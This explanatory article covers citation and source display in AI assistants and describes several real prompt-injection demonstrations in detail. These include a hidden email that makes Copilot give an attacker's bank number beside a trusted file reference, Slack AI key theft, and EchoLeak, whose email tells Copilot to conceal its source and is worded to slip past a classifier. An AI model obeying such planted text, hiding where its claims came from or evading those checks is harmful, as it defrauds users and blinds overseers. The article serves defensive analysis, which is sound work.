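# Source attribution and visual separation of third-party content in AI assistant answers

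## How an assistant answers from other people's text, and how it shows its sources

Source attribution in an AI assistant is the parts of the interface that show where an answer came from, such as the link after a sentence, the list of sources below the answer, the quotation, and the panel that opens the original. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot need it because they no longer answer only from what their language model learned in training. They also search the web, a mailbox or a company's files when a question arrives and write an answer from what they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Much of that material is third-party content, meaning text that neither the user nor the assistant's maker wrote, such as a received email or a web page. Most people who write it mean no harm, but some write to deceive, and then it matters whether the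 reader can see that a claim came from a stranger's email and not from the company's own records.

Suppose a finance clerk needs to pay an invoice and asks the assistant for the bank details of a supplier, Harrow Paper. In the clerk's mailbox, an old message from a colleague has the genuine supplier file attached, which lists an account number ending in 4417. The mailbox also contains an email from an attacker posing as Harrow's accounts department, which gives a number ending in 9082. Harrow is fictional, but security researchers have demonstrated much the same attack on Copilot.

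### Four steps from question to screen

The first step is retrieval, in which search software looks through whatever the assistant is allowed to read and returns the passages that best match the question. Microsoft tells users that Copilot can search the web and a company's emails, chat messages and files. Google says the Gemini model itself determines whether a web search would improve the answer and writes the queries. In the clerk's case, the search returns both the supplier file and the attacker's email because both concern Harrow's bank account. At this stage the software still has full provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from, such as the file's location, the email's sender and date, or the page's address.

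In the second step, software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages into the model's context, the complete text that the model receives before it writes anything. The model receives a passage's provenance only if the developer includes it in the context. If a developer pastes in the text of ten emails without the senders, the model has no way to identify them. In the format that OpenAI recommends to developers, every passage has a short ID such as "block1" and, optionally, a title, a web address and a date. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes optional fields for a document's title and background, which the model receives but cannot cite from.

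In the third step, generation, the model produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This is where the source of a claim is most easily lost. The model paraphrases, merges two sources into one sentence and mixes in things it learned in training, so many sentences have no single source to credit. It also produces the citations, the markers that name or link to a source for a nearby claim. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a study of attacks on citations, points out that in the most common design a citation marker is just another token. Other designs put the source IDs in a separate field, or add citations in a later pass over the finished draft. None of these designs requires the marker to name the source that the claim came from. A model may cite the source that most resembles its output, one in a convenient position, or one whose marker is nearby.

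In the last step, a part of the application called the renderer turns the model's output into formatted text, links and images. It finds the markers, looks up which document each ID stands for and adds the links. A source kept through the first three steps can still be lost here. OpenAI's guide mentions that developers may want to remove the raw markers before display, and Google leaves developers "complete control" over how sources appear. The renderer also displays formatting that the model writes into its own text. xAI notes that its model Grok may insert an image result as Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, in place of a numbered citation.

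### One stream of text

Attackers exploit the second step. Once software has joined several inputs into what Microsoft calls "a single stream of text", the model cannot reliably tell the user's commands from outside data. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the resulting attack "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker plants text in third-party content to change what an assistant says or does when it reads that content. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly and only needs to place the text in something it will read, such as an email or a web page. Microsoft (2025) adds that a plain text file also works, with no special format or encoding.

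Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a request is command and which part is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may have no equivalent fix. A model has no internal categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that orders the system to approve it, and the model may act on the line as if the recruiter had written it.

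Developers can mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it more easily. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole passage. It also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the text. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, which makes a successful attack less likely but cannot guarantee that every attack will fail.

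A second limit matters more for attribution. An attacker who emails the clerk may not need to give any instruction. An email that states Harrow's "new" account number contains a planted claim, a false statement that an attacker puts in third-party content so that the assistant repeats it. MITRE's *ATLAS*, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has an entry on content written to be retrieved, which can accompany a prompt injection or stand alone in a document or email. A rule against obeying outside instructions does little against a planted claim on its own, because the clerk asked for a fact and the email supplies one. If the assistant repeats it, the clerk's remaining defence is what the screen shows about where the number came from.

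### The displays, and who produces them

Inline citations are the most familiar way to display sources. The model places a marker containing a source ID, and software turns the ID into a link. In Copilot, a user who hovers over a citation can open the source file or ask a further question about it. OpenAI says the purpose of citations is to build trust and help readers verify an answer, and Google also mentions building user trust. Only readers who check the source benefit from being able to verify the answer, but the link may well increase trust among everyone who sees it. For web search results, OpenAI requires developers to make inline citations clearly visible and clickable.

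Software compiles the source list, which usually sits behind a button at the foot of the answer. Microsoft promises "complete visibility" into the sources that Copilot referenced. When OpenAI launched web search in ChatGPT, it presented the links as a way to learn more, and its *Introducing ChatGPT search* quotes a publisher who expected them to bring a wider audience. But a list is a loose form of attribution. ChatGPT's includes "other relevant links" beside the cited ones and does not tie entries to claims. The list's place on the screen can also change. Screenshots from August 2026 in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* show it moved behind a three-dot menu, possibly as a test.

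A link to the original lets the reader view the source outside the assistant. Copilot, for instance, offers to open a cited email in Outlook. When the renderer builds the link from its own record, the address is as reliable as that record. If the model writes the address into its text instead, the address may be wrong or come from an attacker. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

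A verbatim quote is text copied from a source without change and shown as the source's own words. Either the model or software can produce one. When a model writes out the quote itself, the wording is correct only if the model copies it accurately. On Anthropic's platform, the model instead outputs only a pointer in a standard format, and software then fetches the exact passage, so the wording cannot change. Anthropic's reason is that this lets developers and users verify answers. NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of uploaded documents, shows the full quote when the reader hovers over a citation and jumps to its place in the document when the reader clicks. Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* says this helps users check accuracy. For very short sources, NotebookLM cites the whole document rather than a specific passage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

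Text shown in quotation marks beside a source link may be the assistant's own words. Google's sample code for Gemini's web search prints a link to a news site and, beneath it, a line in quotation marks labelled "Cited text". That line is the part of the model's answer that the citation applies to. A developer who used this layout in a public product would show readers the assistant's paraphrase as if the news site had published it.

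Quote blocks, which set a passage apart with an indent or a vertical bar, carry a similar risk. In Markdown, the model writes a symbol at the start of a line, and the renderer draws the block around the text that follows, whether the model copied it, paraphrased it or made it up. Software could instead copy the text into the block directly from the source, but readers can't tell from the block's appearance which method was used. The makers' guides give reasons for using citations, quotes and links, but not for using quote blocks.

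Software alone produces a separate panel, at least when the panel loads the original document. Copilot opens a selected source in a pane beside the conversation, as part of the same promise of visibility. In that pane, the clerk would see the attacker's message as an email with its sender and date, rather than as a sentence in the assistant's prose.

### Existence, support and causation

A reader who sees a link after a sentence is likely to conclude that the source exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the sentence came from it, but each of these conclusions can be wrong independently of the others.

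It is easiest to ensure that a cited source exists, because software can look up an ID and reject one that matches nothing. Anthropic's *Citations*, in its May 2026 version, guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". This means that the cited passage exists, but it may not support the claim. A source supports a claim if a reader would find the claim stated or implied in it. To check this, a person or another model has to compare the claim with the source.

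The causal source is harder to identify. It is the source whose removal would most change the answer, whether or not the answer cites it. Guo tests for it by deleting sources one at a time and measuring how far the answer shifts. A reader cannot tell from the screen which source it is, though a NotebookLM user can run a crude version of the test by unticking a source and asking again. Suppose the model took the number 4417 from an old invoice but cited the supplier file, which has the same number. The citation supports the claim but misidentifies its cause, which does no harm in this case. If the model instead took the number from the supplier file and cited that file, but swapped two digits, the citation would identify the cause correctly but would not support the claim.

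Attackers can exploit these gaps. MITRE lists citation manipulation under the code AML.T0067.000 and defines it as manipulating the citations in an AI system's response to make the response appear trustworthy. The entry has three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to data that the attacker supplied. (Guo credits MITRE with a fourth, "authority bias", which is not in the entry.) MITRE grades the technique "demonstrated", whereas it grades phishing "realized". An answer can also have no citation at all. The clerk's screen might show any of the following.

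| Case | Answer on the clerk's screen | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did it cause the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | Harrow Paper's account ends in 4417. Source: Harrow supplier file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented source | Harrow Paper's account ends in 9082. Source: Harrow bank confirmation letter | No | No | No |
| Wrong source | Harrow Paper's account ends in 9082. Source: Harrow supplier file | Yes | No | No |
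| Attacker's source | Harrow Paper's account ends in 9082. Source: email, "Harrow Paper: updated bank details" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No citation | Harrow Paper's account ends in 9082. | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

The invented letter is the easiest to catch if it appears as a marker that software can look up. If the model only mentions the letter in a sentence, the renderer has no ID to reject. The wrong source is more dangerous, because the link works and opens a file that the clerk has good reason to trust. Citing a trusted source for a planted claim that it does not support is called citation laundering, and Guo has produced it in the laboratory. Opening the file and comparing the digits will expose the fraud, but a clerk who only recognises the file's name will feel safer than with no citation.

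Without a citation, the clerk has only the assistant's answer to judge by, and may trust the attacker's number because the assistant has been reliable before. An attacker can try to cause this trust transfer. Greshake and colleagues found that injected text could make a search assistant selective in the sources it displayed.

A citation to the attacker's own email passes all three tests: the message exists, it gives the number 9082, and the number came from it. Attribution has worked as designed, but the clerk can still send the money to a thief. The sender's real address would help, as would knowing that nobody at the company has corresponded with it before, but an inline citation may show neither. It may instead show a title, which for an email is the subject line the attacker wrote.

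## Copilot and Slack AI: answers whose sources an attacker chose or hid

In 2024, security researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to produce a screen that closely matches the clerk's most dangerous one, a false account number beside a link to a trusted file. Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security company Zenity, presented the attack that August at the Black Hat security conference. In the demonstration, an outsider sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gives the attacker's account number and cites a legitimate file.

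### A false account number beside a genuine file

References were at first an obstacle for Bargury's team, because the victim could see where the number came from if Copilot cited the malicious email. Bargury wrote "References enable detection" on a slide in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024). Bargury joked on another slide that everyone checks references all the time, but the team still set out to control them.

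Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* describes how Copilot makes a reference, which the researchers learned by reading the traffic between Copilot's servers and its client, the part that runs on the user's device. The model cites a source with a marker that gives the source's number in the list of what Copilot retrieved for the question. The client then renders the link using details from a separate record that the model never receives, so the link is the same whatever sentence the marker follows.

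The researchers could make Copilot print references it would otherwise have left out, and put them wherever they wanted. This worked only for files, emails and websites already on the list. Besides affecting the reader's trust, a reference carries the sensitivity label of the original file, which companies use to audit and restrict the use of confidential data.

MITRE breaks the bank-details attack into fourteen steps, about half of which are preparation. The researchers found that Copilot indexes every email that reaches an inbox, even if the recipient never opens it. By questioning Copilot, they learned the name of its internal search function, the format of its citation markers, and the labels that separate one part of its context from another. One important label was a fixed keyword that marks where a file's contents begin. According to Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's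 RAG System*, Copilot gives the model each retrieved file as a block, with the title, file type and date first, then this keyword, then the contents. The researchers then refined their wording by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot.

The researchers' email began with a planted question about the supplier's bank details and an answer giving the attacker's account. They worded it to match what an employee would ask, so that the search would return it. They put Copilot's own keyword for file contents in front of it, so that the model would treat it as an extract from a real document. In the rest of the email, they instructed Copilot to use the email as its only source, disregard everything else the search had found, and give a single reference with a particular marker. They hid this text from human readers, and it took effect whenever Copilot retrieved the email.

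MITRE classifies the instruction about the marker as citation manipulation. Its case study does not explain why the marker displayed a different file when the instruction had assigned it to the email. The most likely explanation is that the client used only the marker's number and displayed whichever source had that number on its list.

The user saw the attacker's account number and a reference to one of their own files. "This is still pointing to valid information that this victim actually created," Bargury told Schwartz (2024) in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, adding that nothing indicated a different source. Zenity's list of the demonstrations in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) describes this one as manipulating banking information "while keeping original file references for trustworthiness". Simon Willison, a programmer who had no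 part in the work, wrote that the video shows information from an attack beside an incorrect reference to a source document.

A user who opened the referenced file and compared the digits would probably have found a different account number, since Bargury's description suggests that the file contained the supplier's genuine details. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an earlier test in which the researchers had in mind a user who is too lazy to look in an Excel file and asks Copilot instead. The reference gives that user a reason not to check the file. Even a careful user would learn only that the answer was wrong, because the file has no trace of the email. The user might assume that Copilot had made an ordinary error, pay the right account, and leave the email in the mailbox for Copilot to find again.

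Microsoft did not dispute the findings. Its head of AI incident detection and response told Wired that the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems, according to Lazzaro's *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (2024). Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) also describes joint work on mitigations. According to the post, Copilot had ten security mechanisms, and none stopped the attack. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, had not caught it either as of 11 August. The post mentions no change to how Copilot produces references. Bargury expected Microsoft to block the wording that had overridden Copilot's instructions, and he expected to find a replacement within minutes, or a few hours at most.

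### Two Slack AI answers with different citations

Slack AI answers questions using the messages in a company's Slack, a workplace chat service. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user never joined. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor described two attacks on it in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*.

In the first, a user had saved an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but no access to that channel. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there instructing Slack AI to answer any question about the key with an error message and a link for logging in again, and to put the key in the link's address. When the user asked Slack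 AI for the key, the search returned both the user's message and the attacker's, and Slack AI displayed the false error. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker.

The answer's only citation led to the user's own private channel. Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, although the answer's visible wording came from it. A manual search would hardly have helped, because the message was not on the first page of results. PromptArmor considers this incorrect behaviour, because Slack AI should cite every message that contributed to an answer.

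The citation was accurate about the key inside the link, which did come from the private channel. If anything, that made the citation more misleading, because a user who opened it would have found their own note and no reason to doubt the error message. The only visible clue was the link's address, which appeared when the user hovered over the link.

PromptArmor's second attack was ordinary phishing. Another message planted in a public channel caused Slack AI to reply with a link to the attacker's site when the user asked for a colleague's messages. This time the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citation behaviour seemed "fairly stochastic", meaning it varied by chance. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate how often Slack AI would have cited the attacker.

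Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, but the attacker does not seem to have arranged this. The planted message that PromptArmor published for the first attack contains no instruction about sources, and MITRE's separate case study of Slack AI includes no citation-manipulation step. Bargury's team, by contrast, worked hard to keep their email out of Copilot's references.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August, and on 19 August Slack replied that it found the evidence insufficient. Slack said that the information in the first video had been posted to a public channel, "as shown in the reference", and that every member of a workspace may search public channels. In PromptArmor's published account of the key theft, the reference leads to a private channel, so the two companies may have been discussing different recordings. In either case, Slack's reviewers treated a citation that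 Slack AI had produced during an attack as evidence of where the information came from.

Slack later fixed the flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels*. But by the time of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI had also begun to answer from uploaded files and connected drives. PromptArmor had not tested this, but thought an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because an employee could download a PDF and upload it to Slack without knowing it contained hidden instructions.

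### EchoLeak and the instruction not to mention the email

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported another attack on Copilot to Microsoft. The team named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider's email caused Copilot to put sensitive information from the user's files or messages into the address of an image. The user's browser then loaded the image without a click, which sent the information to the attacker.

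The email did tell Copilot not to mention it. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), by the head of the team, Itay Ravia, the researchers worded the instruction as a request that the recipient never refer to the email, for compliance reasons. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch instructions aimed at the assistant, so the researchers addressed the whole email to a human reader and left out any mention of AI or Copilot. An employee could have taken the request for an ordinary office rule. Ravia lists four protections that the attack bypassed: Copilot's "reference mentions", the classifier, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a browser rule about where images may come from.

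Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in their case study *EchoLeak* that Copilot never referred to the email or indicated that an outside message was involved. The victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. Reddy and Gujral worked from the public record and did not repeat the attack, and Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably Copilot followed this instruction.

A reference could not have prevented the theft, because the browser loaded the image as soon as the answer appeared, but it could have helped someone discover the email afterwards. Ravia's team had divided the email into sections, each presented as a complete guide to a staff matter such as onboarding or leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. An employee who asked about leave and saw a stranger's email among the sources would have had good reason to report it. Without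 the reference, the email could stay in the mailbox unreported until the next question. Reddy and Gujral classify this step partly as a failure of security logging and monitoring. That seems right, since a company needs to know which message caused a leak before it can remove the message or look for copies in other mailboxes.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Labs published details of EchoLeak on 11 June. Microsoft said the attack had not affected any customers.

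### What a citation is worth when an attacker steers the model

| Demonstration | What the answer contained | What the answer cited | Did the attacker give an instruction about citations? | What the user would find by opening the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot bank details, 2024 | The attacker's account number | A legitimate file | Yes | Probably the genuine account number |
| Slack AI key theft, 2024 | A false error message with a link | The user's private channel | No | The user's own note of the key |
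| Slack AI phishing, 2024 | A link to the attacker's site | The attacker's public channel | None reported | The attacker's message |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An image that sent data to the attacker | Not the attacker's email | Yes, to leave the email out | Nothing about the email |

In all of these attacks, the search had to return the attacker's text before the model could act on it, so the software that passed the text to the model could record where it came from. But Copilot's client displayed only the sources that the model named, and the attacker's text included instructions about which to name. PromptArmor tested Slack AI from the outside and could not see how it made citations, but the results varied, as one would expect if the model chose the citations there too.

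An attacker who takes control of the model can tell it to cite a trusted file, which undermines the main security use of a citation. Readers check sources partly to find out whether an outsider influenced the answer, but a list of only trusted files would look the same whether or not an attacker had controlled the model.

A citation to an unfamiliar source is a useful warning. When Slack AI cited a channel that the user had never heard of, for example, the user had a reason to stop before clicking. But an answer without such a citation is not necessarily safe.

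The attackers' control was far from complete, so checking the source sometimes works. They could not make Copilot cite a source it had not retrieved, they did not stop Slack AI from citing the phishing message, and the file in the bank demonstration probably contradicted the answer. *Phantom References* advises companies to train users to verify references and compare important details with the original. That advice would probably have saved the money in the bank demonstration and exposed the phishing link. It would not have helped the owner of the API key, who would have opened a genuine note, or the victim of EchoLeak, whose answer gave no path to the email.

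Automatic checks have the same problem if they only look at the citation. Reddy and Gujral suggest, among many other defences, requiring every claim to cite a permitted source. The bank answer would have passed because it cited a legitimate company file, and the answer with the stolen key would have passed too. They also propose hiding any content derived from untrusted text, but that requires a record of which source each part of the answer came from, and the model does not keep one. They suggest a simpler measure as well, a notice such as "includes external source". If software sets the notice from its own record of what the search returned, an instruction to the model cannot remove it.

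PromptArmor's standard, a citation for every message that contributed, is hard to meet because software can record which messages it gave the model but not which of them influenced the answer. It could instead list everything it retrieved, which would have included the attacker's text in all four demonstrations, though perhaps among a dozen harmless items.

### The case that filters and patches have solved this

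Microsoft and Slack have fixed the specific vulnerabilities involved in EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack, and some later changes protect against more than a single vulnerability. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain kinds of links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it, and has reportedly given companies options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Restricting those messages would also protect attribution, because an email that never reaches the model cannot influence the answer or its citations. But the clerk's real suppliers also write from outside the company, so Copilot might ignore their emails too.

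Similar attacks have continued to work since 2024. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak about five months after Bargury's talk, and it began the same way, with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved and followed. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* makes this point under the heading "The Same Techniques Still Work", almost a year after Zenity disclosed the attack path. In a later Zenity demonstration, the victim asked Google's Gemini for a customer's bank account and got the attacker's, according to SecurityWeek. Zenity demonstrated this alongside attacks on other companies' products. The weaknesses in ChatGPT and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, were patched, but Zenity says the vendors marked the rest "won't fix".

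Copilot had another serious flaw in 2026 (Taler, 2026). Researchers at the security company Varonis combined a newer way of getting instructions to the model with two ordinary web security bugs. This let them steal emails, login codes and company files through Copilot's enterprise search after a single click by the victim. *SearchLeak* does not show that an attacker can still swap Copilot's references. But it shows that researchers were still finding ways to steer Copilot a year after the EchoLeak fix, and an attacker who can steer the model has most of what is needed to manipulate its citations.

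Many of the fixes also target data theft rather than false answers. An attacker stealing data needs a way to get it out, such as a link or an image, and Microsoft can block each of these as it learns of them. Blocking them doesn't stop the bank attack, which only has to display a false account number because the victim makes the transfer. To prevent that, Microsoft would have to stop the model from acting on the email, and the company describes its techniques for marking outside text as only probabilistic.

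These incidents are limited evidence. The researchers work for companies that sell security products, and they published successful demonstrations without reporting how often the attacks failed. Lazzaro points out that Bargury's attacks were proofs of concept, with no evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Ravia tested a version of Copilot that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and today's models may ignore more planted instructions. But Bargury's 2024 post cites a view common among hobbyists who break models, that more advanced models are easier to break because they offer more to attack.

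If newer models do resist attacks better, attackers will falsify citations less often. But when an attack succeeds, the citations will be as unreliable as they were in 2024, unless the product no longer lets the model choose them. Microsoft's changes to Copilot, as Reddy and Gujral describe them, restrict what the model reads, but the model still chooses which sources to cite.

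## Email and web page summaries: outside text in the assistant's voice

When a user asks for a summary of one email, they know which source the assistant used but may not be able to tell who wrote each line of the summary. A line might report what the sender wrote, be the assistant's own remark, or be a notice from Google or Microsoft, and all three can look the same on the screen. The user chose the email, so an attacker has no citation to falsify, but the attacker can make a security warning appear to come from Microsoft, which people take more seriously than a warning from a stranger.

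### Warnings that seem to come from Google or Microsoft

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, published an attack of this kind on Gemini for Workspace, the version of Gemini built into Gmail and Google's other office products. Figueroa, who manages the programme, explained in *Phishing For Gemini* (2025) that the attacker writes a harmless email and adds an instruction in white or zero-size text. Gmail shows the instruction as blank space, but Gemini receives it in the email's underlying code. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini adds to its summary a warning that someone has stolen the recipient's password and a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect.

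Other researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published defences, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked in July 2025. 0DIN rated the attack's social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send it as bulk spam but the recipient still has to ask for a summary. Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the attack and that it was constantly hardening its defences, according to SC Media's *Phishing potentially facilitated by Google Gemini exploitation*.

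In January 2026 the security company Permiso reported much the same weakness in Copilot. Its report, *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, compares three places where a user can ask for a summary: the Summarize button in Outlook, which puts the summary at the top of the message; the Copilot chat pane beside the message; and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat application. In the first test the planted instruction was blunt and the email contained little else. Copilot detected the attempt and refused to summarise the email.

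When the researchers then surrounded the instruction with more ordinary business text, the three places responded differently. The Summarize button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored or refused the instruction but sometimes obeyed it, depending on the email program. Teams was the easiest to manipulate, and gave a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end. Permiso doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so this ranking is the researchers' impression, not a measured success rate.

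These differences are hard for users to account for because all three are called Copilot. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may ask again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work. The refusal is useful only if the user recognizes it as a warning and not a fault in the product.

Permiso then planted a fake security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to click. In some tests Copilot also searched the user's recent Teams messages, as the email instructed, and put what it found in the link's address. A user who clicked would have sent those messages to the attacker while believing they were securing their account. Permiso adds that theft is not guaranteed, because it depends on what Copilot is allowed to read and on the company's other protections.

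Permiso reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it by 28 January, and over the next two days traced part of the cause to how certain versions of its applications displayed text and handled links. On 17 February Microsoft confirmed that it had begun releasing fixes in phases, and on 11 March it told Permiso that the fixes had reached every affected product. The next day Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, crediting Permiso's Andi Ahmeti, and Permiso published its findings.

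Microsoft titles the flaw an "information disclosure" vulnerability but mostly describes phishing. In the advisory, which GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026) reproduces, Microsoft writes that a malicious email could make Copilot present "authoritative-looking phishing messages". It rates the flaw as important and lists twenty affected apps, all for phones and tablets except Outlook for Mac. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, but this fix requires customers to update their apps, so a phone with an old version may still lack it.

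### Live links and images in ChatGPT's answer

Permiso's next disclosure, on 29 May 2026, concerned web pages. Firefox lets a user send the page they are reading to ChatGPT for a summary. The researchers added instructions to the end of a README, the page that introduces a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and then asked for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly and continued straight into a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. They got the same result from an ordinary web page on their own server, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* stresses that the flaw is not in Firefox, which only passes the page on.

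The attack required both the model and the renderer to fail. First, the model followed the instructions and wrote the false notice in Markdown, including the link. Then the renderer made the link clickable, as it would any link the model writes. Nothing in the answer labeled the link as coming from the page or distinguished it from one that ChatGPT had offered itself. Ahmeti's proposals for rendering outside content are aimed at the renderer's failure.

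The answer could also include the attacker's images. ChatGPT's web client loaded them automatically, which gave the attacker's server the user's IP address, the browser type, and the exact time ChatGPT displayed the answer. That is enough to confirm that a particular person has read a particular page through ChatGPT, which could help in planning a later attack. The researchers also made the answer display a QR code. A user can hover over a link to see where it leads, and a browser or company filter may block a known bad address. Scanning a QR code with a phone bypasses the computer's protections.

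Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April through OpenAI's disclosure programme, which marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso submitted a fuller version on 1 May. The programme classified that one first as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already told OpenAI. On 7 May, Permiso asked for clarification of the wider impact. Its account, published three weeks later, mentions no fix, so it remains unclear whether ChatGPT still behaves this way.

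OpenAI had protections in this area before Permiso's report, but it built them to stop data theft. In December 2023 ChatGPT began to check whether an outside image was "safe" before displaying it, as Willison noted in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes later safeguards against an attacker who hides private data in a web address. One of them, Safe Url, checks whether an address would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, and if so asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. A phishing link or QR code can use an address the attacker chose in advance, with nothing from the conversation in it, so a check for leaked data would have nothing to detect.

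### A summary that contradicts the email

A suspicious reader may wonder why a false alert appears in an otherwise accurate summary. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint demonstrated an attack that is harder to notice, in which hidden text replaces the email's facts in the summary. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes two emails about an invoice that Gibney prepared, which looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained hidden text that gave a different amount and date and instructed the summariser to use them without mentioning the instruction or the visible version.

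Gibney wrote down what would count as success before running the test, then had each email summarised ten times.

| What the summary contained | Normal email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, more than five times the real one | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The deadline in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

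None of the ten false summaries mentioned the instruction or hinted at a conflict. Outlook displayed 537 characters of the email, while the summariser received 1,009. The only visible trace was extra white space above the sign-off, and Gibney explains that an attacker could easily remove it.

The attack succeeded in all ten runs, but the test was narrow. Gibney tested one message on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a summariser built for the test with a one-line instruction and none of the usual safeguards. Gibney describes this as the most vulnerable way to build one. The model also ran at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from its choice of words, so the ten runs were close to one run repeated ten times. According to ReversingLabs, Gibney claims that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, but the experiment cannot establish that. It does show that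 a false summary can be complete and internally consistent, with nothing in it to make the reader look further.

Even an attacker who writes the whole email probably benefits from hiding the false figure, because everyone who opens the email sees a harmless message. Suppose the attacker sends our clerk an email whose visible text gives Harrow Paper's genuine account number, ending in 4417, and whose hidden text gives one ending in 9082. The summary contains the thief's number, but a colleague who reviews the email finds nothing wrong with it, and neither does a filter that compares the visible number with the company's records.

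### What the reader finds in the original

A link to the original lets readers check the assistant's version against the source only if they see the same text the assistant read. With an HTML email (one written in the code used for web pages), they may not. The assistant may read the code, which contains every word along with styling such as colour and size, while the reader sees only what the email program displays. When Copilot opens a cited email in Outlook, the user sees the displayed version.

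Hidden text in an email can cause an assistant to make a false claim in its summary. Even if the summary correctly cites the email, a reader who checks the email will not find the claim there.

The reader's conclusion depends on the attack. With the invoice, they would see that the summary doesn't match the email and would probably trust the email. That prevents the wrong payment but, as in Bargury's bank demonstration, the reader may just blame the assistant and leave the email in the mailbox.

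The false security alert is worse, because checking may make it more convincing. A careful user who reads "someone has signed in to your account" in a summary might follow the assistant makers' advice and open the email to see whether the sender wrote that. They find an ordinary message about a meeting. Because the warning isn't in the email, it seems to have come from Microsoft or Google, as the attacker intended, and the user has a stronger reason to click.

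Web pages can hide text in the same way. After OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to paying customers, The Guardian tested it on pages with hidden text and found that this text could make ChatGPT assess a product positively despite negative reviews on the same page. The hidden text could be an instruction or just a lot of praise. A shopper who opened the page would have seen the negative reviews and not known why the summary was positive.

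The most direct remedy is to give the model only the text that the reader can see. Gibney puts this first among the defences, and Figueroa makes a similar recommendation to Google and other providers. Readers could then check a summary against the original email, because any claim that reached the model would also be visible to them. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a generative AI security project at OWASP, a software security non-profit, told ReversingLabs that this is also an easier problem than detecting malicious instructions. Software can check whether an email contains a lot of text that its recipient cannot see, without having to judge whether a sentence is an attack.

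Filters for hidden text will miss some of it. Barracuda, an email security company, lists four common ways to hide text: HTML comments, invisible styling, encoding as strings of letters and digits, and zero-width characters. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI*, supports removing hidden content but calls it an arms race, in which every new encoding trick opens another hole. Filtering hidden text also doesn't help when the attacker leaves the text visible at the bottom of a long email or README, where few people who wanted a summary would read it, though a reader who opens the original might find it.

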